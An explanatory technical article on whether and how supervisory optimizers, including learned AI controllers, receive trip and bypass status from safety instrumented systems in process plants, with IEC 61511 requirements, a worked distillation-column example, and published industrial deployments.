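# Feedback from safety instrumented system trips and bypasses to supervisory optimizers

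## What are a safety instrumented function and a supervisory optimizer?

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is the equipment in a process plant that shuts down all or part of a unit when a measurement reaches a fixed limit. Refineries, chemical works and gas plants all have these systems. Each protective action, such as closing a valve when a pressure gets too high, is a safety instrumented function (SIF). It has three parts: a sensor, a logic solver that compares the reading with the limit, and a final element, usually a valve, that carries out the action. The SIS is separate from the basic process control system (BPCS), the ordinary control loops and operator displays that run the plant from minute to minute.

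A supervisory optimizer is software above those control loops that chooses their setpoints to make more product or use less energy. Plants have used such software for decades. Some of it now learns its decision rule through training, and some acts without operator approval. The optimizer and the SIS work on the same equipment. How the plant's engineers connected the two determines whether the optimizer receives any signal when a safety function has acted or when someone has disabled one.

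Most of the safety vocabulary comes from IEC 61511, the international standard for SIS in the process industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009) reproduces the text of the 2003 first edition unchanged. The IEC published a second edition (2016) and amended it in 2017, so the older wording is a guide to the concepts but not to current compliance.

### A column and its layers

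In an invented distillation column, steam heats the reboiler at the base and boils the liquid there. The vapour rises through the column to a condenser at the top, where cooling water turns it back into liquid. If vapour arrives faster than the condenser can handle it, the pressure climbs. Realistic pressures for the example come from *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), training slides in which a Honeywell safety engineer works through a simple pressure vessel rated for 5 bar.

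| Layer | When it acts | What it can command |
|---|---|---|
| Control loops (BPCS) | Continuously, holding about 3 bar | The feed, steam and cooling-water control valves |
| Supervisory optimizer | Every few minutes | The targets of the feed and steam loops |
| Alarm and operator | Alarm at 3.5 bar | Any target or control valve, the optimizer's on/off switch, the emergency stop |
| SIS | 3.75 bar | A separate block valve in the steam line, which it closes |
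| Relief valve | 4.0 bar | Nothing; the pressure itself pushes it open |

The pressure loop holds the pressure at 3 bar by adjusting the cooling water. In this example, the optimizer gives the steam loop a target, say eight tonnes an hour, and the loop adjusts its control valve until the flow matches. The optimizer never moves a valve itself, so it affects pressure only indirectly. More feed and more steam produce more vapour, and on a hot afternoon the condenser may have little capacity left. The distance between the current pressure and the trip point is the margin, and it is 0.75 bar in normal running.

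The SIS overrides the layers before it because the steam line has two valves in series. The steam loop moves the control valve, and only the SIS moves the block valve. Once the block valve is shut, no steam can flow, whatever the position of the control valve or the target set by the optimizer or the operator.

The SIS is kept separate from ordinary control because a failure of ordinary control is one of the main events it exists to catch. The Bureau of Indian Standards text does not let designers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. Any risk reduction they claim for such a system as a protection layer must be less than tenfold. If one faulty pressure transmitter served both the control loop and the trip, the same fault could drive the pressure up and prevent the trip from detecting the rise. The standard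 therefore requires the SIS to be independent enough that ordinary control cannot compromise it. Its diagram of protection layers does not show a supervisory optimizer separately. Nobody relies on the optimizer for protection, and the SIS has to work even when the optimizer's targets are bad.

### One trip from start to finish

During normal operation, the high-pressure SIF measures pressure but does nothing visible. Power to a solenoid holds the block valve open, so a loss of power closes it. Engineers call this de-energize-to-trip.

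Now suppose a cooling-water pump stops. Vapour keeps rising, the condenser can no longer keep up, and an alarm sounds when the pressure passes 3.5 bar. The operator may have time to cut the steam by hand. If not, the pressure reaches 3.75 bar. This is a *demand*, a process condition that requires the safety function to act. The logic solver removes power from the solenoid and the block valve closes. This action is the *trip*. The sensor, logic solver and valve must together finish responding within the process safety time, defined in Goteti's slides as the interval between the original failure and the hazardous event that would follow if the function did nothing.

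Without steam, the boiling subsides and the pressure soon falls back below 3.75 bar, but the block valve stays shut because the function has latched. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires an SIS to hold the process in the safe state until someone starts a reset, unless the safety specification for that function provides otherwise. The latch prevents a column with a failed cooling pump from heating up again as soon as the pressure drops and then tripping a second time.

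Resetting the function and restarting the column are separate steps. An operator finds the cause of the trip, confirms that the column is fit to run and resets the function, which allows the block valve to open. The column is still cold or cooling, and off specification, so someone then has to restore steam and feed in a controlled order. The latched period and the restart can last far longer than the excursion that caused them, and the optimizer's usual model of the column is wrong throughout.

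Trips and demands do not always occur together. A transmitter that wrongly reads above 3.75 bar causes a spurious trip, which shuts the block valve when there is no demand. A block valve stuck open is a worse fault, because it cannot close when a demand occurs, and the relief valve at 4.0 bar is then the next barrier.

The average chance of that second outcome is the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Faults of this kind stay hidden until a test or a demand exposes them, so the chance that one is present grows with the time since the last test. For a device with a hidden dangerous failure rate λ and a test interval T, Goteti derives the approximation

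PFD (average) ≈ λ × T / 2

and adds up the three parts of the function. With yearly tests, a transmitter that fails this way once in 100 years contributes 0.005, a logic solver that fails once in 1,000 years contributes 0.0005, and an ordinary valve that fails once in ten years contributes 0.05. The total is 0.0555, or roughly one failure in every eighteen demands, and nearly all of it comes from the valve. A valve ten times as reliable brings the total down to 0.0105. The standard sorts functions into safety integrity levels by PFD, and level 2 runs from 0.001 to 0.01, so even the better valve just misses it.

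The PFD is the probability of failure per demand. The demand rate, which is how often demands occur, is a separate number, and an optimizer can change it by running the column at a smaller margin, without any change to the SIS.

### Bypass and maintenance override

People sometimes need to keep a safety function from acting. A technician who calibrates the pressure transmitter on a running column will make it read falsely high, which would trip the column without some precaution. A *bypass* is any deliberate state in which a safety function cannot act while the plant may still be running. A *maintenance override* is a bypass placed on a sensor or function for testing, calibration or repair.

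Plants use the words "bypass" and "override" loosely. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* treats bypass, override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting as synonyms. Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override* distinguishes bypass from override, a difference that matters more for software than for people. In that article, a bypass prevents the logic solver from carrying out the shutdown but may leave the live measurement visible, while an override typically forces a device or logic state to a preset value regardless of real conditions. An optimizer that reads a forced signal could therefore receive a steady, plausible but false number. The wider sense of "bypass" covers both cases because the protective action is unavailable in both.

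While the high-pressure trip is bypassed, the column runs normally and a demand can still arrive, but no trip follows. The chance of failure on demand is effectively 1 until the bypass ends, whatever the reliability calculation gave. Operating procedures are supposed to make up for this. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* reproduces clauses of IEC 61511 that call for compensating measures and operating limits for as long as the SIS is disabled or degraded.

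After a trip, the steam is off and the column is in its safe state, but the optimizer's steam target no longer has any effect. During a bypass, the steam target works as before, but the column has one fewer protective barrier.

### Classical and learned optimizers

Classical optimizers come in two main forms. Model predictive control uses a dynamic model of the unit, which engineers usually fit to step tests on the plant. Every minute or so, it computes the series of setpoint moves that best meets its objective over the next hour or more within limits that engineers have set, applies the first move, and computes again from fresh measurements. Real-time optimization is slower, using a steady-state model that includes prices to pass down new economic targets every few hours. In both, an engineer can read the limits in the configuration. A learned optimizer instead gets its model or decision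 rule from data or training. In reinforcement learning, for example, an algorithm tries actions, mostly in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts its rule towards actions with higher rewards. The boundary is not sharp, since fitting a model to step tests is also a way of learning from data, but a trained rule may keep within a limit that is not written anywhere an engineer could read it.

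Many learned systems still only make recommendations. In November 2026 Evonik described one it uses to separate 1-butene, an energy-intensive distillation task. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results. The software shows its recommendations on a dashboard, and the operators decide what to do. The company reports a steam saving of around six percent.

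Other supervisory optimizers can act on the operator's behalf. The petrochemical company Borouge and the automation supplier Honeywell tested AI-run operations in a live production environment at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell Powers Industry First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that Borouge announced the completed proof of concept on 7 January, after trials in 2025. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports a claimed potential of up to 20% more efficiency and 20% less downtime, but these figures are projections from a trial, not results from routine operation. In June, Honeywell (2026) launched the underlying product, Experion Cognition, as a platform for "making recommendations and automated decisions", with agents that resolve anomalies for the operator. Honeywell also reports that in several pilots the platform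 made predictions an average of five to ten minutes before alarm incidents. On the column, the software would therefore act below 3.5 bar, before the alarm that calls on the operator. The launch announcement promises increased safety but does not mention trips, bypasses or the SIS.

A longer record exists for a real distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of rubber materials. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, operators there used to adjust two valves about every fifteen minutes to hold a level steady while recovering waste heat. Engineers trained a reinforcement-learning model on a simulator. For six months, operators entered its accepted recommendations by hand, and in January and February 2022 it ran the column by itself for 35 days without a manual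 takeover. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the model in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). By the plant's account, the model has now run for more than four years, including through regular shutdowns, without model-related problems, and it cut steam use by about 40% in its first year compared with manual control. It works a level lower than the optimizer in the invented column because it drives valves directly instead of passing targets to a loop.

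The ENEOS engineers placed rule-based limits around the model and kept the existing alarms and interlocks active. Their production technology manager, Yoshiro Sakura, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa (2025) describes a similar arrangement at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learning agents control acid gas removal through the existing control system so that they can use the plant's safety functions. Both accounts establish that the safety equipment can stop the process regardless of the AI, but they don't explain what signal, if any, the AI then receives.

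### A command that stops meaning what it meant

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can be used to describe this gap. In the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a controller issues control actions to a process, receives feedback from it, and maintains an internal representation of it called the process model. The control algorithm uses that model to choose each action, so a wrong model can produce an unsafe action even when every component works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) adds that the process model draws on feedback "and other information", which could include facts that no process sensor measures.

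For the column's optimizer, the control action is a steam target and the feedback is a stream of flows, temperatures and pressures. Its process model includes the premise that steam flows when the target calls for it, a premise so basic that it may never have been written down. In a trained decision rule, the premise may exist only implicitly, in the pattern of responses that training rewarded. A trip makes the premise false because a second controller closes a valve that the optimizer does not control. The optimizer can then raise the target and the steam loop can open its control valve fully, but no steam reaches the reboiler. The *STPA Handbook* lists as a common flaw an algorithm that assumes its earlier commands took effect, with no feedback to correct it. The handbook's example is an aircraft autobrake that withholds a braking command because it wrongly assumes an earlier one worked.

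A trip shows up in the process data. Steam flow drops to zero and the column cools, so an optimizer might infer the cause, although a failed flow meter or a closed hand valve could look much the same at first. A bypass does not change the process data before a demand occurs, so a column at 3.6 bar can send the optimizer identical readings whether its trip is working or bypassed. Information about the bypass can reach the optimizer only from the SIS or from the people who placed the bypass.

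## Which safety-system states must the optimizer know, and is it told?

A safety function can be in at least nine states that call for different behaviour from an optimizer. In most of them, the optimizer's process model makes a false assumption unless the optimizer receives a status signal. The examples in the table come from the column's high-pressure trip, except in the start-up row.

| State | What is true on the column | False premise without the status |
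|---|---|---|
| Available | The trip will close the block valve at 3.75 bar | None, if the optimizer assumes this state by default |
| Tripped and latched | The block valve is shut and no target brings steam | Steam flow will follow the steam target |
| Ready for reset | The pressure is normal and the cause is gone, but the valve stays shut until someone resets the function | Normal pressure means that steam is available again |
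| Sensor overridden | The trip logic receives a preset value instead of the live pressure | The preset value is the real pressure, or the trip still responds to the real one |
| Whole function bypassed | Nothing closes the block valve at 3.75 bar | The trip will stop an excursion |
| Start-up bypass | A low-level trip is off while the column fills | Every trip is in force during start-up |
| Degraded voting | Fewer sensors than the design calls for decide on the trip | Missed trips and spurious trips are as rare as the design intended |
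| Under test | A technician injects a false pressure or moves the block valve part of the way | The change in the pressure reading or steam flow comes from the process |
| Status unknown | Any of the other states may hold | The last status received is still correct |

A low-level trip often needs a start-up bypass, because an empty column would set it off before anyone could fill it, but a high-pressure trip seldom does. According to Instrumentation Tools, a website for instrument engineers, plants usually create start-up bypasses by forcing values in the programmable logic. The site prefers bypasses built into the trip logic, which leave a better record. A forced value may not set any status bit that other systems can read.

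Degraded voting takes some arithmetic. Suppose the trip has three pressure transmitters and closes the valve when any two read high. With the transmitter failure rate used earlier and yearly tests, λ × T is 0.01. The usual approximation for two-out-of-three voting is (λT)², so the transmitters contribute 0.0001 to the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Now one transmitter fails, and the result depends on how engineers configured the logic:

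- If both survivors must read high, the contribution rises to λT, or 0.01, a hundred times the original figure. With the better block valve from the earlier example, the PFD of the whole function goes from about 0.0056 to 0.0155, which takes it out of safety integrity level 2.
- If either survivor can trip the column, the contribution falls to (λT)²/3, or about 0.00003. Protection improves slightly, but one false reading now shuts off the steam.

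These formulas ignore faults that disable several transmitters at once, so the real figures are worse. The optimizer can receive the same pressure reading in both configurations.

### Why process measurements cannot replace status

Let y stand for all the process measurements the optimizer has received so far. By Bayes' rule,

P(bypassed | y) = P(y | bypassed) × P(bypassed) / P(y)

Below 3.75 bar, a bypass leaves the measurements unchanged, so P(y | bypassed) = P(y), and Bayes' rule gives P(bypassed | y) = P(bypassed). If the plant bypasses this trip for 1% of its running hours, the best estimate of the probability of a bypass at 3.6 bar is 1%, however much data is available. The estimate changes only when the pressure passes 3.75 bar and the steam keeps flowing, which is too late to be useful.

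If technicians calibrate on weekday mornings, or operators cut the feed before they place a bypass, the hour and the feed rate are weak evidence of whether the trip is bypassed. A constant pressure reading can also indicate a forced signal, because a live pressure always fluctuates a little. These clues are least useful for an unplanned repair at night on a separate SIS transmitter that the optimizer doesn't read.

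A trip is easier to infer because it stops the steam. A failed flow meter can look the same at first, but the column stays hot, so the temperatures distinguish the two after a few minutes. A closed hand valve cools the column exactly as a trip does, so waiting doesn't help to tell them apart. An optimizer that doesn't receive the safety function's status can therefore infer from process data that it has lost the steam, which is enough reason to stop raising the target, but it can't infer that the function has latched or is ready for reset.

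### From the logic solver to the optimizer

On most plants the operators can see much of this status already. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, describes the common arrangement: the SIS and the BPCS share one set of operator displays, and the display software runs on a server that communicates with both over a digital protocol. An optimizer is usually further along the same route. On the column, the route could have five steps:

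1. The SIS logic solver sets status bits for each function, such as "tripped" or "bypassed".
2. A gateway copies some of those bits to the BPCS.
3. The BPCS shows them on the operators' displays and raises alarms.
4. The historian, the plant's database of time-stamped values, stores some of them.
5. The optimizer reads its inputs from the historian or directly from the BPCS.

Each step passes on only the values an engineer has configured. *Today's SIS*, an older trade article by LePree, noted that gateways between control and safety systems from different suppliers limit the amount and detail of the information. A summary bit meaning "some bypass is active in this unit" may be enough for a display but leave the optimizer unable to determine which trip is bypassed.

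The *STPA Handbook* gives four ways feedback can leave a controller with a wrong process model, and all four can occur with SIS status. The feedback may not exist, it may arrive late or never, it may be incorrect, or the controller may misinterpret or ignore correct feedback.

The optimizer may get no feedback about a bypass, either because an engineer never mapped its tag (the named data point) to the historian or because it has no tag. IEC (2016), the second edition of IEC 61511-1, counts a pipe that carries fluid around the final element as a bypass. If someone opens such a line around the column's block valve, steam can flow after a trip, and the logic solver has no record that the line is open. A wire jumper that keeps power on the valve's solenoid also defeats the trip without changing anything in the logic. The only trace of either bypass may be a paper permit in the control room.

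If the BPCS polls the SIS every second, the historian takes a value every minute and the optimizer runs every five minutes, a change in SIS status can take just over six minutes to reach the optimizer. This delay matters little for a trip that stays latched for hours. After a new bypass, however, the optimizer can raise the steam target at least once as if the trip were still working.

A broken link is worse because the last value can remain indefinitely. Kenexis expects a communication failure to raise a fault alarm, but the bypasses inside the SIS stay as they were. In its recommended design, an operator can still cancel them with a key switch wired directly to the SIS. The historian may then show "bypassed" long after the trip is back in service. If a technician instead places a bypass at the SIS while the link is down, the historian may keep showing "available". An old value isn't enough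 to identify a broken link, since many historians store a new value only when something changes, and a healthy status bit may not change for months.

The optimizer may get incorrect feedback if it reads a request or a command instead of the resulting state. In a design that Kenexis calls quite common, the operator sets a software bypass switch in the BPCS, but the SIS accepts the request only while a hard-wired enable key is on. If the key is off, an optimizer that reads the software switch will register a bypass that the SIS has refused.

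The "tripped" bit has a similar weakness. It may record only that the logic solver commanded the valve to close, while the valve is stuck open or a jumper still powers the solenoid. *OperAItor* (2026) includes this kind of fault in a simulated chemical plant for AI agents, where an interlock can command a pressure valve to open fully while a fault in the vent prevents the discharge from rising. On the column, the steam flow meter and a position switch on the block valve would each help detect such a fault. A "tripped" bit while steam still flows at eight tonnes an hour is probably the most urgent combination of signals the optimizer could receive.

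An optimizer can misread a status bit if engineers use 1 to mean "healthy" on one safety function and "bypassed" on another. A learned optimizer trained in a simulator without an SIS may also ignore a bypass bit connected after training, because it never learned to respond to one.

### One-way designs

Some plants separate optimization from control by letting data flow only outwards. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, promotes a design called NAMUR Open Architecture, which copies plant data to monitoring and optimization software through a second channel without affecting the existing automation system. NAMUR's recommendation NE 177 covers the gateway on that channel. According to Process Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation*, NE 177 defines three security zones: core process control, on-site monitoring and optimization, and off-site monitoring and optimization.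 The gateway out of core process control must pass data in one direction, without any feedback.

One-way transfer suits trip and bypass status well. The column's SIS and BPCS would be in core process control and the optimizer outside it, so no error in the optimizer could travel back to the SIS through that channel. However, a strictly one-way receiver cannot request a missing value again. It also needs a regularly changing signal, often called a heartbeat, to distinguish a failed link from a working one with no new data. Any status that engineers left out at an earlier step would still be missing.

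An optimizer that acts on its own must also send its targets back to the control system. NAMUR covers this separately in NE 178, under the name Verification of Request. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) demonstrates it on a small water tank. An outside application could read plant data but could not write to a valve. Instead, it sent a request, such as closing the inlet valve, to a server that checked the sender's credentials and the plant owner's conditions. A second server translated the request into plant variables and rejected it if the water level was below the midpoint between its limits.

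A plant owner could add SIS status to such conditions and reject any increase in the steam target while the column's trip is latched or off. The rejection message would give the optimizer some feedback even if it had no SIS status input. Pakala and Diedrich did not test this application.

### What IEC 61511 requires, and for whom

IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition of Part 1, with its 2017 amendment, as current. The clauses below come from the 2016 text.

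The main display rule is written for the operator and requires SIS status that is critical to maintaining a safety function to be available as part of the operator interface. The clause says this information "may include", among other things, that a protective action has occurred, that someone has bypassed a function, that voting has degraded, the status of sensors and final elements, and diagnostic results. The list covers most of the states in the table above, though "may" leaves the choice to the designer. It has barely changed since the 2003 edition, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text shows.

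The operator must receive an alert when any part of the SIS is in bypass, but IEC allows this "via an alarm or operating procedure". A plant could therefore comply through a written procedure, with no electronic signal for that bypass. Every bypass must also be authorized, indicated and recorded in a bypass log, but the clause does not require the log to be electronic.

The display and bypass rules apply to people. Other clauses mention machines only as parties to data exchange. The design of the SIS program must document the data it exchanges with the BPCS and with peripherals such as printers and data storage. The recipients do not include a supervisory optimizer or any other automated decision-maker. The edition does mention artificial intelligence, which it prohibits in general-purpose logic solvers that a plant wants to use at safety integrity level 2 on the basis of past experience.

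Two broader clauses could still cover an optimizer. The safety requirements specification, which sets out what the SIS must do, has to describe all interfaces between the SIS and "any other system". Before start-up, the plant must confirm that the SIS communicates properly, where required, with the BPCS or any other system or network, including during a data overload. An engineer who wants the optimizer to receive bypass status can therefore make that a requirement and have the link tested. However, if the optimizer reads a copy of that status from the historian, its connection is arguably not an interface of the SIS, and the two clauses may not apply.

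The rules are much stricter about data going into the SIS. When the BPCS sends information to the SIS, the plant must confirm that the correct information has arrived and that the SIS's safety integrity is intact. Incorrect data from the BPCS must not compromise safety, and a failed communication interface must not prevent the SIS from reaching or holding a safe state. The 2003 edition required the SIS to be able to communicate with the BPCS without affecting the SIS's safety functions. The 2016 wording applies "when the SIS is able to communicate", so it does not presuppose a link.

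These inward rules matter for any optimizer with broad write access to the BPCS, because the BPCS often contains the software bypass switches. IEC requires bypass switches to be protected against unauthorized use, for instance with key locks or passwords. When the hard-wired enable key is in its normal position, the SIS ignores all bypass requests, regardless of the source. Kenexis warns that without proper control, the key can stay in the enable position far too much of the time.

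### What published deployments disclose

Published accounts of learned optimizers in process plants provide little evidence on whether the optimizer receives trip or bypass status. Neither Yokogawa's account of the Fadhili gas plant nor Control Global's account of the ENEOS Materials column lists the AI's inputs or identifies either status as one of them.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the ENEOS Materials staff were not worried about AI control, because the plant has safety instrumentation and "we can simply stop the AI". During the 35-day trial, operators telephoned several times to ask whether they could stop it. This feedback path works, but it depends on a person noticing the problem and acting. Yokogawa does not say whether the software would also detect a trip by itself.

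The largest published input count comes from a different company in the same group. ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks began continuous autonomous operation of a crude oil distillation unit at the Kawasaki refinery in January 2024 (ENEOS, 2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists 930 sensors to monitor and 24 key factors to control on that unit. The count does not show how many of those sensors, if any, are SIS transmitters or valve position switches.

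Suppliers describe routes by which safety-system status could reach the optimizer. An article in the *Q3 2025 Issue* of PTQ, a refining magazine, describes a trained controller that runs on site and connects to the plant's advanced process control or distributed control system, so it could read a status bit held there. Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* describes a manual route in which operators can change the controller's constraints during abnormal operation. On the column, an operator who knew about a bypass could lower the upper limit on steam. The optimizer would then behave more cautiously without a bypass signal, but the operator would have to remember to lower the limit and later restore it.

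Commercial announcements rarely include tag lists, so the absence of safety-system inputs from an announcement is weak evidence that the optimizer lacks them. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning* (2025) shows that more detailed disclosure is possible by identifying the interlock signals that could roll back or halt a learned controller on a particle accelerator. The accelerator is not a process plant, and these interlocks were added to its standard protection, but the paper does show what happened to the controller when one of them acted.

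### Does an independent SIS make this feedback unnecessary?

The argument for not sending safety-system states to the optimizer is that the SIS is separate from ordinary control. A trip works regardless of the optimizer's output, and the safety calculation does not rely on the optimizer for protection, so withholding the states does not change that calculation.

On this view, a status link could even do harm, because every connection to the SIS is another place for faults and attacks to enter. In LePree's article, Joe Scalia of the safety-system supplier Invensys recalled plants where a worm or a disgruntled former employee had attacked the system and the safety systems ended up bypassed or turned off. An optimizer that receives a signal that the trip is healthy could also run closer to the trip point, and managers could begin to treat the optimizer as a protection layer that no one has qualified.

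The argument holds if the trip is available and demands are no more frequent than the designers assumed. IEC requires the safety requirements specification to record each function's assumed sources of demand and demand rate. Independence protects the function from the optimizer's faults, but it doesn't keep the demand rate at the assumed value.

The argument fails for a bypassed trip because the block valve will not close, even though the SIS is still fully independent. If the plant's compensating measures include a lower steam limit, the optimizer has to keep to it. The limit must reach the optimizer through a status signal or an operator's change to its constraints, or the optimizer must be switched off.

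The objection about new connections applies much more to data going into the SIS than to data coming out. A note in the standard states that the SIS and the BPCS can exchange operating information as long as this doesn't compromise functional safety. Scalia also wanted the two systems to share data, through a link that the safety system controls and can act without. On many plants the BPCS already displays SIS status and sends bypass requests to the SIS, which is the riskier direction. Copying a status bit from the BPCS to an optimizer adds no connection to the SIS.

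Even with read-only access to safety-system status, an optimizer could still be set to run closer to a trip point when the trip is reported as available. Engineers can prevent this with an asymmetric rule for the optimizer's limits. A bypass, a latched trip or an unknown status may tighten the limits on steam and feed, but an "available" status never loosens them beyond their normal values.

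## What happens if it keeps optimizing against a tripped unit?

An optimizer that receives no trip signal keeps calculating steam targets after the high-pressure trip. The targets have no effect at the reboiler, but the calculations still change the steam loop, the neighbouring units and the optimizer's own model. Most of the trouble comes when someone resets the safety function and steam flows again.

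### The order of command

The simulated plant in *OperAItor* processes the command to each valve in a fixed order, which the paper writes as three functions:

u_sup = A_sup(u_BPCS, a)

u_SIS = A_SIS(u_sup, q)

u_act = F(u_SIS, f)

Here u_BPCS is the control loop's request, and a is the supervisor's request, which can change u_BPCS. The states of the safety functions are q, and an active function replaces the requested value with its own. Equipment faults, f, then determine what the valve delivers, u_act.

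A_SIS passes a to the plant unchanged while no safety function is active. After a trip, it returns the same safe value for every input, so changing a has no effect.

The override works valve by valve. In the *OperAItor* plant, a low reboiler level cuts off the steam and the bottoms withdrawal and leaves the other commands alone. High column pressure also stops the feed and the upstream reactor's heating and outlet flow, and it fully opens the cooling water. The trip on the invented column closes only the steam block valve, so the optimizer still controls the feed.

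### Windup in the steam loop

The steam loop uses proportional-integral control. One part of its output is proportional to the present error, which is the target minus the measured flow. The other part, the integral, adds up the error over time, which brings the flow to the target without offset. The online text *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* traces windup to a setpoint that the process cannot reach, such as 120°C for a heater with a maximum of 100°C. The error never returns to zero, so the integral keeps growing. A trip likewise makes every steam target above zero unreachable.

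Suppose the column is running at a high load, with a steam target of 20 tonnes an hour instead of eight and the control valve 50% open. The loop has a gain K of 1% per tonne an hour and an integral time Ti of 5 minutes. The trip takes the flow from 20 to 0, the target stays at 20, and the error e is 20. After t minutes, the output has risen by

K × e + (K / Ti) × e × t = 20% + 4% × t

The output therefore steps to 70%, then climbs by 4 points a minute and reaches 100% after 7.5 minutes. When an operator resets the function an hour later, the block valve opens in front of a control valve that is already fully open. If the valve is linear and the steam pressure is constant, the steam flow can reach 40 tonnes an hour, twice the rate before the trip.

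The proportional part of the loop reacts as soon as the flow meter registers steam. With a fast valve, it brings the opening down to about 71%, which still passes nearly 29 tonnes an hour. The remaining error comes from the integral, which is 30 points too high. The loop can only remove those points while the flow is above target:

excess steam = 30 × Ti / K = 150 (t/h) × minutes = 2.5 tonnes

This is exactly the amount of steam the column missed in the 7.5 minutes before the output reached its limit. The integral makes up the shortfall after the restart, when the column may be least able to take the extra vapour. If the condenser cannot condense it, the pressure rises to 3.75 bar and the trip acts again.

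The calculation already includes ordinary protection against windup. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a controller that freezes the integral when the output reaches its maximum or minimum. That protection does nothing between 70% and 100%, because those are normal valve openings. Without the protection, the integral would grow for the whole hour, and the valve would stay fully open for more than 40 minutes after the reset unless the trip acted first.

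### Targets raised to recover production

An optimizer that runs every five minutes might raise the steam target by 1 tonne an hour each time production is below plan. This is a sensible correction while the column is running, but during an hour's outage it raises the target from 20 to 32 tonnes an hour.

The higher target hardly affects the control valve during the outage, because the valve is fully open after a few minutes anyway. After the reset, however, the loop brings the flow to 32 tonnes an hour, 60% above the rate before the trip, and holds it there. The extra 12 tonnes an hour add up to the loop's own 2.5-tonne excess in less than 13 minutes. The loop's excess dies away, but the optimizer's continues until a later run or an operator lowers the target.

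An upper limit on the steam target keeps it from rising indefinitely, much as anti-windup limits the integral term in the control loop. With a limit of 24 tonnes an hour, the target can still reach 24, which is too much for a cold column. A model predictive controller may set the target to the limit at its next run, because its model still predicts that steam will yield product. A learned rule may do the same if more steam was the right response to low production on a running column in training.

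A trip signal doesn't remove the optimizer's incentive to catch up. If its objective counts the whole day's production, the best-scoring plan after an hour's outage may be to restart quickly and run at the upper limits until midnight. Refinery practice is the opposite, and AFPM (2024), the trade association of US fuel and petrochemical makers, advises in training slides on catalytic crackers that "It is never an emergency to put or keep feed in the unit."

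### Load on connected units

Feed still enters the column. With no steam, almost no vapour rises, so the liquid that should have left at the top flows down to the base. The level loop there opens the bottoms valve and sends cold, off-specification liquid to the next unit. If the optimizer responds to the low overhead production by raising the feed target, more of this liquid goes downstream.

If a second column draws on the same feed tank, an optimizer that maximizes their combined production has a good economic reason to move feed to the column that still works. But the trip in this example began when a cooling-water pump stopped. If both condensers use the same cooling water, the second column has less condensing capacity than usual when the extra feed arrives. Its margin of 0.75 bar shrinks, and it may trip too.

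Ordinary control loops can absorb much of the purely physical disturbance. When the block valve closes, for instance, 20 tonnes an hour of steam is suddenly left for other users, and pressure in the steam main rises. *OperAItor* disturbed the steam pressure in a simulated plant and found that the controlled temperature moved by at most 0.35 K before returning to its setpoint. Control loops cannot correct a deliberate transfer of load in this way, because the optimizer has changed the targets they follow.

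When one unit stops doing its job, the effects can reach units several steps downstream. *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes* (Garcia, 2021), a master's thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, simulates an ammonia plant in which the catalyst in one reactor loses 90% of its activity over five minutes. That reactor removes carbon monoxide, so more of the gas reaches a methanation unit three steps downstream, where it reacts and gives off heat. The outlet temperature there rises by more than 80°C. The simulation didn't involve a trip, but a trip that stops a purification step could cause a similar disturbance downstream.

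Freezing every target after a trip isn't always safe either. According to AFPM, a catalytic cracker's reactor must stay at a higher pressure after a trip so that it acts as an inert barrier between hydrocarbons in the fractionator and air in the regenerator. Operators or automatic controls must keep regulating that pressure while the unit makes no product. An optimizer that still set pressure targets for production could weaken the barrier.

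### Corrections to the model

Most predictive controllers and real-time optimizers compare their predictions with measurements and use the difference, or residual, to correct the model, often by adding a bias to each prediction. This correction compensates for slow changes such as heat exchanger fouling.

Suppose the column's model predicts 40 tonnes an hour of overhead product from 20 tonnes an hour of steam, and each five-minute run moves the bias by a fifth of the residual:

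new bias = old bias + 0.2 × (measured product − predicted product)

During the outage the measured product is zero, so after an hour, or twelve runs, the bias is −40 × (1 − 0.8¹²), about −37 tonnes an hour. When the column is back to normal, the corrected model predicts less than 3 tonnes of product an hour from a steam flow that actually yields 40. An optimizer with a production target will then request more steam. Once normal production resumes, the bias halves about every 15 minutes, so the model is wrong for most of the restart.

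The size of this error depends on whether the model's input is the steam flow target or the measured steam flow. With the measured flow, the model predicts almost no product from zero steam, so the residual stays small. This doesn't help when a safety function closes a valve in a line without a flow meter.

A learned model can be corrected more drastically. In *Machine Learning in Model Predictive Control, Operational Safety and Cybersecurity*, Wu (2020) developed neural-network models of a reactor that update during operation when their prediction error passes a threshold. This is useful when the process really has changed, but a trip would also push the error past the threshold, and the update would then train the model on data from a column without steam.

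### Interference with the operator

After a trip, the operator's goals differ from the optimizer's objective. The operator may want to cut the feed to a minimum, keep the column warm, or empty it for a repair. If the operator lowers the feed target from 60 to 20 tonnes an hour while the optimizer is still on, the next run can raise it back to 60 within five minutes. The operator then has to find out why the feed is rising while still responding to the trip.

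During a restart, the operator may want 5 tonnes an hour of steam for half an hour so that the column heats evenly. An optimizer with a model of normal running will raise this target on each run, because it is far below the economic optimum. The operator can prevent this by switching the optimizer off, but they are already dealing with alarms, and the optimizer may have made several moves before anyone does so.

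### What forcing loops to manual removes

Process control engineers solved part of this problem long ago. After a trip, many control systems force the loop to manual or make its output track the valve's actual position. When the loop returns to automatic, it starts from that position.

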